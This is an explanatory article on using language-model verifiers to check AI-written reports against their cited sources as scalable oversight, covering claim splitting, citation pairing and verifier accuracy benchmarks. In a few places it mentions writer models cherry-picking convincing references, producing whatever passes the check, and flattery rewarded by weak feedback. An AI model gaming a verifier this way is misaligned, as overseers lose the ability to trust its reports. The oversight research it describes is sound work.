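# Using Language Models to Check Claims Against Sources: How Reliable It Is and What Oversight It Can Support

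## Checking claims against sources as a form of oversight

Checking citations with a language model is one way to supervise AI-written text. One model, the *writer*, produces a report with references. A second model or program, the *verifier*, compares each statement with its cited source and passes the doubtful ones to a person. This method is part of scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI output that is too long, plentiful or difficult for people to judge unaided.

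### Why human judgement runs short

Developers depend on human judgement both during training and after release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns from their preferences. After release, people read what the model writes and decide whether to act on it. Problems arise when the reader cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. The damage compounds in training because, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*, unreliable feedback can reward misleading or flattering output. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-written research towards looking correct to human judges, so the errors left in it are likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

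Scalable oversight has been defined in two ways. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares this with a 2016 definition, which concerns how to make good use of limited human attention. Google DeepMind's researchers prefer to call the first problem "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean spreading oversight over many inputs. Their ideal, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is a judgement as good as a person could reach if they understood all the system's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of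 AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before that output exceeds expert understanding.

Reports with citations raise both problems. A deep research system, an AI agent that searches many sources and writes a long report with references, finishes in minutes. The hard part for the reader, according to Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, is tracing which passage supports which sentence. Even PhD-level specialists were right only 60.8% of the time when they judged verifiable claims of this kind unassisted in *DeepFact* (Huang, 2026). References can also mislead readers. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat the number of references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

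Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which people supervise a model with the help of assistant models they have supervised in the same way. Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which non-experts question a model in conversation. They chose tasks at which the model does better than most people but still makes frequent mistakes. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than people working unaided. The trial was small, with five people on each of two tasks, and the researchers excluded one participant per task who had outscored the model without its help. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

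Fact-checking is a convenient test case for oversight because it is already hard for people. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher adds that its right answers are arguably more objective than judgements of quality or preference.

### Where the method came from

Research on checking claims against sources predates the reports it is now used to check. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 short claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning. Annotators then judged the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the original sentence. The researchers' baseline program both found adequate evidence and gave the right verdict for only 31.87% of test claims.

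In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to browse the web and save passages as it went, so that the people rating its answers could work from those passages instead of doing their own research. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's GopherCite to attach a quotation to each answer, which gave readers even less to do. Their software could force the quoted words to match the retrieved page exactly, but human raters still had to judge whether the quotation supported the answer. They found 80% of the best version's answers to a filtered set of factual questions both plausible and supported. That share rose to about 90% when the system declined the 30% of questions on which it scored lowest.

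Elicit, a company whose product searches and summarises academic papers, then handed the rater's job to a model. In the method of George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, a model splits a summary into claims and estimates, for each claim $i$, the probability $p_i$ that the source backs it. Multiplying gives a score for the whole summary:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

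The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, which its authors call a simplification. The score also falls quickly as the number of claims grows, so twenty claims at 0.95 each give 0.36. George and Stuhlmüller estimated that GPT-4, summarising eight abstracts at a time, made 0.84 unsupported claims per summary. When GPT-4 was given the claim-by-claim criticisms and asked to revise, the estimate fell to 0.46. When it was asked instead to criticise its summary as a whole and then revise it, the number of detected errors rose by 37%.

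### The argument and its weak points

The argument that checking claims can serve as oversight, and not just as proofreading, starts from the premise that a single claim is much easier to judge than a whole report. A *claim* here is one statement that a reader can understand on its own and that a source could support or contradict. FEVER's annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each. *Factored Verification*, Elicit's announcement of the work, says that this smaller task is easier for both models and people. The experimental evidence for models is mixed. ChatGPT detected faulty summaries with 71.2% accuracy when it checked each claim in a separate step, and 63.3% when it listed and checked them all together. For GPT-4, the difference was negligible, with 76.2% for separate checking and 75.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary. The premise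 is also in doubt because taking a sentence out of a report can change the sentence's meaning, and because some claims are *multi-hop*, which means that no single passage establishes them and the checker has to combine several by inference.

Checking claims against sources is attractive for safety because the task is narrow enough that a verifier weaker or less trusted than the writer may be able to do it. Seeing whether a paragraph reports a certain result takes less skill than writing the literature review. Elicit concludes that weak or "weakly aligned" models (ones that do not reliably pursue what their users want) could supervise stronger ones. Its own results only partly support this, because checking was the step that needed the better model in its experiment. GPT-4 produced better criticisms than ChatGPT, which wrote and revised well enough.

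Ordinary verifier error can undermine this premise, and so can *memorised knowledge*, where the verifier answers from what it learned in training instead of from the source. Deliberate or trained-in deception is a worse threat. Rewarding a writer for passing the check encourages it to produce whatever passes, and Nakano and colleagues warned that their training encouraged the model to cherry-pick references that raters would find convincing.

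A verifier can show the passage behind its verdict, so a person can read the passage and check the verdict. Nakano and colleagues argued that judging how well sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true, and that unambiguous instructions for it are easier to write, so raters agree more often. Using a verifier for oversight depends heavily on this premise, because a verdict nobody can inspect is more AI output that needs supervision.

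This kind of oversight is harder when evidence is missing, because a verdict of "the source does not say this" has no passage to point to. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. Oversight also fails when the verifier flags more citations for human attention than people can check. People may also follow the verifier when it is wrong and they would have done better alone. Jain and colleagues observed this *over-reliance* with some kinds of AI assistance.

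The argument also assumes, though its proponents seldom say so, that a report is trustworthy if all its claims have support. A report can pass every citation check and still leave out studies that disagree, or draw a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. For an AI-written research paper, much of the relevant evidence is in the paper's *artefacts* (its code, data, logs and result files) rather than in the texts it cites.

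### Existence, topic, support and truth

A reader can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it is on topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. Checkers often answer only one of these questions and treat the answer as settling the others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks for deep research systems test whether the source supports the claim but not whether the cited URL exists. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which working links and relevant pages create false trust in citations that fail factual checks.

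*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition of support, which it calls being "attributable to identified sources". A statement $s$ is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". In the paper's running example, a passage gives the birth date of the Beatles guitarist George Harrison as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The passage supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader must do the subtraction. "He was 25 years old" does not qualify until it is rewritten to specify who "he" is and when he was 25. Annotators judge whether a statement is understandable before they see the source, because they tend to forgive vagueness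 when the source is in view.

The four answers come apart easily:

- *True, but the source does not exist.* A report states Harrison's age correctly and cites a biography that nobody wrote.
- *The source exists but is off topic.* The same sentence carries a working link to a page of film running times.
- *On topic, but no support.* One AI-written summary in George and Stuhlmüller's study said that a 2002 paper had found shorter waiting times for the patients of certain British family doctors. The abstract said only that the paper investigated the question.
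- *Supported, but false.* Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as supported.

Menick and colleagues also measured how much these properties can differ. They paired each correct answer with a random sentence from the Wikipedia article that contained the evidence, and raters judged 3.5% of the pairs plausible and supported. The figure was 51.3% with the sentence whose wording most resembled the question and answer, and 83.5% with the paragraph a human annotator had picked. The answers and articles were the same throughout, so a page's relevance is weak evidence that a passage from it supports the answer. In a separate test built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. This is partly because GopherCite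 answers with supporting quotations, and true answers can be hard to find quotations for. Few pages state, for example, that Red Bull does not make wings grow.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately set aside whether a claim is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to be judged by other means. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) does the same for scientific claims, because labeling a claim true or false overall would require a systematic review by a team of experts. Checking a claim against a source takes little work largely because it doesn't involve such a review.

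### Verdicts and error rates

FEVER set the usual options for a *verdict*, the verifier's answer: supported, contradicted, or not enough evidence. The last two are easy to confuse. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer doesn't rule out the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two nationalities. Thorne and colleagues therefore told annotators to choose "not enough information" unless a source was more explicit. Wadden and colleagues give each pair of claim and abstract its own verdict, so two abstracts can receive opposite verdicts for the same claim. Some schemes add a fourth verdict for such conflicts.

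To score a verifier, researchers compare its verdicts with *gold labels*, the answers that people have approved. For deciding what to flag, "contradicted" and "not enough evidence" can both count as unsupported. Here are invented counts for 200 citations:

| | Gold label: supported | Gold label: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| Verifier flags | 8 | 28 | 36 |
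| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of unsupported citations that the verifier passes, here 12 of 40, or 30%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of supported citations that it marks as unsupported, here 8 of 160, or 5%. Accuracy is 90% despite the missed citations because most citations in the set are supported, and a program that accepted every citation would be 80% accurate.

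Cohen's kappa corrects for that kind of easy agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate to expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is 0.90 and $p_e$ is $0.82 \times 0.80 + 0.18 \times 0.20 = 0.692$, so kappa is about 0.68, compared with zero for the program that accepts everything.

Published figures do not always match these definitions. George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with every "supported" verdict and 66% of the "unsupported" ones. These are shares of the verifier's verdicts, like the 28 of 36 flags that are right in the table, so they cannot be read as false acceptance or false rejection rates. The perfect score for "supported" may also overstate GPT-4's accuracy. George and Stuhlmüller said they would probably have missed many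 of the errors without GPT-4's criticisms to point them out, and they had no such criticisms for the claims GPT-4 accepted.

Kappa also measures agreement between people, which limits how informative a verifier's score can be. In Wadden and colleagues' study, two annotators of scientific abstracts reached a kappa of 0.75. Groups of five reached 0.68 on FEVER, using a version of kappa for more than two raters. Gold labels for long research reports are less reliable. In Huang's study, specialists began at 60.8% and reached 90.9% only after four rounds in which a verifier could challenge the existing label with evidence and the specialists ruled on the dispute.

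## Dividing a report into claims and pairing them with sources

Before a verifier can give a verdict, a program has to split the report into claims and pair each one with a passage from a source. Many wrong verdicts come from errors in this step. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks text against web pages. In an analysis of 30 of the tool's wrong verdicts, failure to find the right evidence caused 53.3%, badly formed claims caused 26.7%, and errors in judging the evidence caused 20%.

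The invented paragraph below illustrates every step in this section. Source A is a university's evaluation of a school reform, and source B is an article in a local newspaper.

> Later start times are the most exciting idea in school reform. In September 2019, Eastmere moved the start of its high-school day from 7:30 to 8:30. Pupils there slept 34 minutes longer on school nights, and their grades rose slightly (A). It may also have made the roads safer, as crashes involving teenage drivers fell from 12 to 7 the following year (B).

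### Finding the sentences and dropping what nobody can check

The program removes the citation markers, records where each one was, and splits the remaining text into sentences. In some formats, the markers must be removed before the text is split. In the medical answers studied in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each marker contained a quotation whose punctuation would have created false sentence breaks. The Eastmere paragraph yields four sentences.

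A model then drops any claim that no source could confirm. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps claims that describe a single event or state, along with any details of time and place needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and hypotheticals, so it would drop the "most exciting idea". People don't find this sorting easy. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three annotators decided which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one.

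In the last Eastmere sentence, the crash figures are checkable, but "may also have made the roads safer" looks like the writer's own interpretation. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction program, rewrites such mixed sentences to keep only the verifiable part. That would remove the suggestion about cause, which is probably what a reader will remember. There is some reason to keep it in a citation check, because a checker can see whether the newspaper article contains the same suggestion.

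### How finely to split

The third sentence reports two findings, and the source might support one but not the other. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. They therefore split text into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a response $y$, and $C$ is the source of knowledge, the response's score is the share of facts that $C$ supports:

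$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average score of its responses, excluding those where it declines to answer. If source A supports the sleep figure but not the rise in grades, the sentence scores one half. A single verdict on the whole sentence would be "unsupported", and the reader would not know which claim lacked support.

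However, splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags until they reach "California exists". Because the formula gives every atomic fact the same weight, such trivial facts raise the score. Splitting can also lose the link between two facts. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source could confirm the victory and the reputation without establishing that one solidified the other. Qualifiers can be lost too. Without "slightly", the claim about Eastmere's grades is stronger than the one the writer made.

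Other tests also disagree about whether small claims are easier to judge. Boonsanong and colleagues' tool did much worse without its splitting step, but Metropolitansky and Larson cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking. Zhang and colleagues asked models to support their claims with word-for-word quotations from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its cited claims under 25 words long and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Length was only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 72.1% of its longest claims. A reasonable compromise is to split where "and" joins two independent findings, but keep qualifiers and causal links attached to their findings.

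### Restoring the missing context

A claim taken out of its paragraph often stops making sense. Boonsanong and colleagues give the example "Headaches are a common side effect of this treatment", which doesn't say which treatment. Song and colleagues criticise FActScore for leaving pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." In their own method, VeriScore, the model is given up to three sentences before the one it is extracting claims from and one after it, and is told to write claims that make sense on their own.

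In the Eastmere paragraph, "there" and "the following year" both depend on the second sentence for their meaning. The location of the crashes is missing, though most readers would assume it was Eastmere. Claimify checks whether readers would probably agree on one interpretation. If they would, it adds the missing words in square brackets to mark them as inferred. If not, it extracts nothing from the sentence. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with each model tested. For oversight, it would be better to pass such a sentence to a person than to drop it, since an ambiguous sentence can still mislead.

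Missing dates are harder to catch. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no word with two meanings, so Claimify may let it through even though whether it is true depends on the year. Metropolitansky and Larson decided against rejecting all undated sentences because so many texts lack dates.

They also propose a test of how much context is enough. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence for both versions, and compares the verdicts. Under this test, the omitted context matters if adding it changes the verdict. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might come from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that he opposes healthcare regulation, which would wrongly count against the sentence. The risk is smaller when the verifier reads only the cited source,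 but a wrong guess about context still produces a claim the writer never made.

After these steps, the Eastmere paragraph has become four claims:

1. In September 2019, Eastmere moved the start of its high-school day from 7:30 to 8:30.
2. After the change, Eastmere's high-school pupils slept 34 minutes longer on school nights.
3. After the change, the grades of Eastmere's high-school pupils rose slightly.
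4. Crashes involving teenage drivers in Eastmere fell from 12 in 2019 to 7 in 2020.

### What the human evaluations measured

All three studies used people to evaluate their methods, but for different purposes. Min and colleagues' annotators mainly labelled facts from model-written biographies of 183 people as supported by Wikipedia or not. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of these verdicts, depending on which model wrote the biography. The evidence on splitting comes from an earlier step, in which people corrected atomic facts that a model had drafted. They split the model's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model more often split too finely than too coarsely.

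Song and colleagues compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method that tries to extract everything. Three raters saw both lists for 120 texts and chose the one that better covered the verifiable content without adding unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. One of their complaints was that SAFE's claims were repetitive. For example, it turned one sentence into separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

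Metropolitansky and Larson's results make VeriScore look less suitable for oversight. They ran each method on GPT-4o:

| | Claimify | VeriScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that follow from the text | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Checkable sentences that yielded at least one claim | 93.9% | 67.8% | 99.5% |
| Checkable details that the claims covered | 87.6% | 56.1% | 87.4% |
| Uncheckable details kept out of the claims | 88.8% | 96.9% | 26.2% |

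VeriScore's list of claims is clean partly because it leaves out much of what should be checked. The raters who preferred it were comparing whole lists, and may have noticed an absurd claim more readily than a missing one. SAFE's extra claims are the safer fault here, because they waste some of the verifier's time, while a missing claim is never checked.

Claimify has the best balance, although its developers also designed the test. Only the second row of the table relies directly on the annotators' labels. GPT-4o labeled the other rows, and the researchers checked samples of 80. They disagreed with GPT-4o on five of 80 claims in the first row and agreed with 97% of its labels showing which details the claims covered. The methods scored similarly on the context test. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had an acceptable result, compared with about 78% for the other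 methods.

### Deciding which citation covers which claim

FActScore, VeriScore and Claimify were made for checking claims against Wikipedia or the web, so they don't need to identify which source the writer meant for each claim. A citation check does need to identify that source, often from the position of the citation marker alone.

Within a sentence, it is usually clear which claims a citation covers. When two citation markers follow two different findings, *RefVerifier* (2026) pairs each marker only with its own part of the sentence. When several markers sit together at the end, each probably covers the whole sentence. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) examined 71 sentences of this kind, and in every one the annotators had applied all the citations to all the facts.

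Sentences without a citation marker are difficult to pair with a source. *Cited but Not Verified* treats a citation at the end of a passage as also covering all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. This rule fits the output of language models, which often gives one reference for several related claims. But the rule is a guess about what the writer meant, and a wrong guess produces an "unsupported" verdict that is not the fault of the citation.

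Suppose that source A reports the sleep and grade results but refers only to "a later start", and that the writer took the exact hours from a school website without citing it. Under the backward rule, the program pairs claim 1 with source A. The verifier correctly answers "not enough evidence", and the check records a bad citation where the writer had made none. If the program also failed to drop the opening opinion, the rule would attach source A to that as well:

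| Rule | Claims paired with a source | Judged unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A citation covers its own sentence | 3 | 0 (0%) |
| A citation also covers earlier uncited sentences | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| The same, with the opinion left in | 5 | 2 (40%) |

Each row uses the same paragraph, sources and verifier. Claim 1 does have a fault, but the right label is "uncited". The narrow rule has the opposite weakness, because it would miss a failed citation if the writer meant source A to cover the hours.

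Zhang and colleagues tested how the number of sentences a citation is taken to cover affects the share of claims counted as cited. They let a citation cover the nearest $k$ claim sentences before it, stopping at the previous citation. For GPT-4.1 mini, which tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, the share rose from 49.6% at $k=1$ to 86.3% at $k=5$. For GPT-5 mini, which cited every claim, it was 100% throughout. A comparison between two writers can therefore partly reflect where each puts its citations. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) uses a looser rule, which accepts support from sources cited a few sentences before or after the claim. That avoids many false alarms, but a claim with a wrong citation can pass if a neighbouring source happens to support it.

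A model can also attach citations by meaning instead of position. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, ask a model which earlier sentences, $R(s_i)$, a sentence $s_i$ depends on. The sentence then inherits their citations in addition to its own, $C(s_i)$:

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

In their example, one sentence cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency in laboratories. A sentence in the next paragraph, which says that this gain will reduce the land needed for solar farms, inherits the citation. Han and colleagues consider the method robust to wrong links because the verifier accepts a claim only if it finds support in the inherited source. That protects against false acceptance but not against false rejection, since a page about laboratory records may well contain nothing about land, and the claim then counts as "not supported".

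The simplest remedy is to record how each claim was paired with its source and to report inherited citations separately. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which traces errors through deep research systems. They use one label for sentences with no citation and another for sentences whose citations are insufficient. Their method's labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

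### Fetching the source and choosing a passage

The program now has to open the sources. Source B is behind a paywall, so the verifier receives a subscription notice instead of the article. *Cited but Not Verified* counts paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts as failed links, along with pages that no longer exist. This is a fair measure of what the program could open, but it doesn't measure whether the article supports claim 4. The verdict should be "could not check", and it should not count towards the writer's error rate. An address that never existed should count, because the writer invented it. It can return the same error message as a dead link, so a person may have to find out which it is.

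Pages also change. If the newspaper later corrects its 2020 figure from 7 crashes to 8, a verifier reading the new version will reject a claim that matched the version the writer read. Saving a copy of each page when the writer reads it avoids this.

Source A opens but is long. *Cited but Not Verified* cuts pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, before a model judges their relevance. In a university evaluation, the shortened text might end before the results begin. A verdict of "not enough evidence" would then be correct for the text the verifier received, even though the full source contains enough evidence. The program should therefore record which part of the source the verifier read.

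Even when the full text is available, a person or program has to choose which passage to show. Boonsanong and colleagues' tool finds the sentence closest in meaning to the claim and adds the sentences around it. Adding more pieces of evidence improved the tool's accuracy, but adding more surrounding text barely helped. Short extracts can also mislead by leaving out necessary context, which Hirsch and colleagues found in 3.8% of the snippets extracted by one deep research system and 6.4% of those extracted by another.

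Whether a claim is judged to be supported can depend on which passage it is paired with. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy from the twelfth week, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. When a second model searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had chosen the incomplete quotations itself, but if a checking program had chosen them, the error would have been in the check. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because the model that searched for the evidence also decided whether it was sufficient.

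### Uncited claims, omissions and misleading wholes

Checking only the citations in a report misses any claim without one. In Min and colleagues' study, 62.4% of the unsupported sentences written by Perplexity's search-based system in 2023 had no citation, so this method would have missed most of them. *ReportBench* (2025) extracts uncited factual statements in a second pass. The checker must still find evidence for those statements, which takes more work than opening a cited page.

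Omissions are even harder to detect, because the program extracts claims only from what the report says. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. Even if every fact in it is right, the reader won't understand how she became queen. VeriScore penalizes answers with too few claims by requiring a minimum number of supported claims for full marks. This rewards length, but a longer biography could still omit the same fact.

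The Eastmere paragraph has a similar problem. Suppose source A also says that grades rose just as much in towns that kept their old hours, and source B says traffic fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic. Claims 2, 3 and 4 are all supported, and claim 1 is true. Together they suggest that a later start improved grades and made the roads safer, which neither source says. The program dropped the only words that stated any of this openly, so a reviewer who sees just the four claims and their passages is unlikely to notice. A reviewer who also sees the original paragraph, and enough of each source around the chosen passage, can at least see the problem.

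## How accurately models judge support

After a program pairs a claim with a source, the verifier decides whether the source supports the claim. Researchers test this step by giving a model both texts and comparing its verdicts with gold labels. In the studies below, models gave the same verdict as people in 46% to 96% of cases. Differences between the tests explain much of that range.

Many of these studies report *F1*, a score that combines two kinds of error. If $TP$ is the number of supported citations the verifier accepts, $FP$ the number of unsupported ones it accepts, and $FN$ the number of supported ones it rejects, then

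$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

In the earlier invented example of 200 citations, the verifier rightly accepted 152, wrongly accepted 12 and wrongly rejected 8, which gives an F1 of 0.94 for the "supported" label. The F1 for the "unsupported" label is 0.74, because there are fewer unsupported citations and the verifier misjudged a larger share of them. *Macro-F1* is the average of the two, here 0.84.

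### Early results

In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 judged citations from Microsoft's New Bing search engine with about 85% accuracy. The paper warns that this result may be biased because GPT-4 also powered New Bing and was therefore judging its own output.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets of claims and evidence, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of about 80% after extra training on examples from the benchmark. GPT-4, without that training but reasoning step by step, averaged 73.3% on four of the datasets and 78.9% on the other three. Its lowest score was 59.2%, on answers to questions written by specialists, compared with about 50% for random guessing. It judged about half of the unsupported claims in those answers to be supported.

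The researchers also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66%, the model missed a detail or read too much into one. For example, it accepted evidence that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime" as support for the claim that he became a traitor. In another 26.8%, the human annotators could read the whole web page while the model received only an extract, so some of these apparent mistakes were reasonable verdicts on the text it was given. Adding the user's original question didn't help, and sometimes led the model to reject evidence that supported the claim but didn't answer the question.

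SAFE, which the previous section described splitting text into claims, also checks those claims. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It searches Google for each claim and has a language model judge whether the results support it, so its scores depend on the quality of the search as well as the judgement. VentureBeat reported that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts and cost about one-twentieth as much as the annotators. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times.

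Wei and colleagues called this "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that SAFE had beaten underpaid crowd workers, not expert fact-checkers. The figures partly support his objection. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the crowd workers were wrong about at least 21% of the facts and SAFE about at least 7%. These figures exclude any facts that both got wrong. The result also shows how much a verifier's score depends on its gold labels. Anyone who had trusted the crowd workers' answers would have concluded that SAFE was wrong 28% of the time.

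### Eight verifiers on a report with planted errors

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models. The researchers, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, wanted to know whether a cheap verifier could reward models for good citations during training. They generated one long report on 25 topics, including calculus, beekeeping and Antarctic penguins. They then edited about 60% of its claims, introducing 19 kinds of error such as wrong dates, reversed causes, exaggerated figures and citations to irrelevant pages. Software extracted 624 pairs from the edited report, each consisting of a claim and a page it cited.

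For each pair, each verifier judged whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. One planted error stated that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum of terms. It cited a page of an online calculus textbook. The page was relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it did not support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

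By the gold labels, 79.3% of the pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported their claims. The researchers kept the second figure low on purpose to make the test hard. These were the scores:

| Verifier | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
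| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |

The 95% confidence intervals for support all overlap, so the order of the models in that column may be due to chance. Price was a poor guide to quality. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per verdict as GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest model, did best on relevance.

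All eight models scored higher on support than on relevance when measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Their F1 scores were higher on relevance, but F1 doesn't make this correction. A program that called every page relevant would get an F1 of 0.88 on relevance, which only two of the models beat, while one that accepted every claim as supported would get just 0.31 on support.

Part of the trouble with relevance came from the instructions, which asked whether the page provided "supporting information" and so overlapped with the question about support. The models that helped make the gold labels often disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. All eight verifiers were stricter about relevance than the gold labels, marking between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pages as relevant.

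Leung and colleagues call the difference between the verifier's pass rate and the gold pass rate *pass-rate drift*:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{verifier}} - r_{\text{gold}}$$

A positive value means that the verifier is too lenient overall, and a negative value means that it is too strict. Models with similar F1 scores drifted in opposite directions on support. Their published scores imply roughly these counts:

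| Verifier | Supported citations rejected, of 115 | Unsupported citations accepted, of 509 | Pass-rate drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 (18%) | 71 (14%) | +8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 (32%) | 15 (3%) | −4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 (47%) | 12 (2%) | −7 points |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ by only 0.02 in F1, but a reader relying on GPT-5.4-mini would miss about six times as many bad citations, while one relying on GPT-OSS-120B would have to recheck nearly half of the good ones.

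Leung and colleagues conclude that the verifiers' main weakness in judging support was rejecting good citations. The verifiers caught nearly all claims that reversed the truth and about 86% of even the subtlest edits, such as understated figures and half-truths. The conclusion fits the stricter models better than GPT-5.4-mini, since about 43% of the citations that model accepted did not support their claims. It is also based on planted errors. Editors changed about 60% of the claims, but about 82% of the pairs failed, so many unedited claims probably lacked support too, and the detection rates don't cover them.

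The gold labels came partly from models. Six models judged every pair, and a human reviewer then examined all 1,248 of their collective decisions, confirming the 870 that were unanimous and settling the other 378. One reviewer could easily miss a mistake that all six models shared. Two of the eight verifiers were also among the six: GPT-5-mini, which scored best for relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored best for support. On the pairs where the six had disagreed about support, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 fell to 0.672 and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780. This pattern would be expected if helping to produce the labels had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score, though the disputed pairs are also harder and fewer.

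### Comparisons with human judges

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts with those that 15 AI researchers reached independently on 80 claims from reports on computer science. The researchers saw each claim with the excerpts it cited, and were told to call it fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it. The model agreed with them on 69% of the claims, and on 75% of the narrower judgements about whether an individual citation supported its claim.

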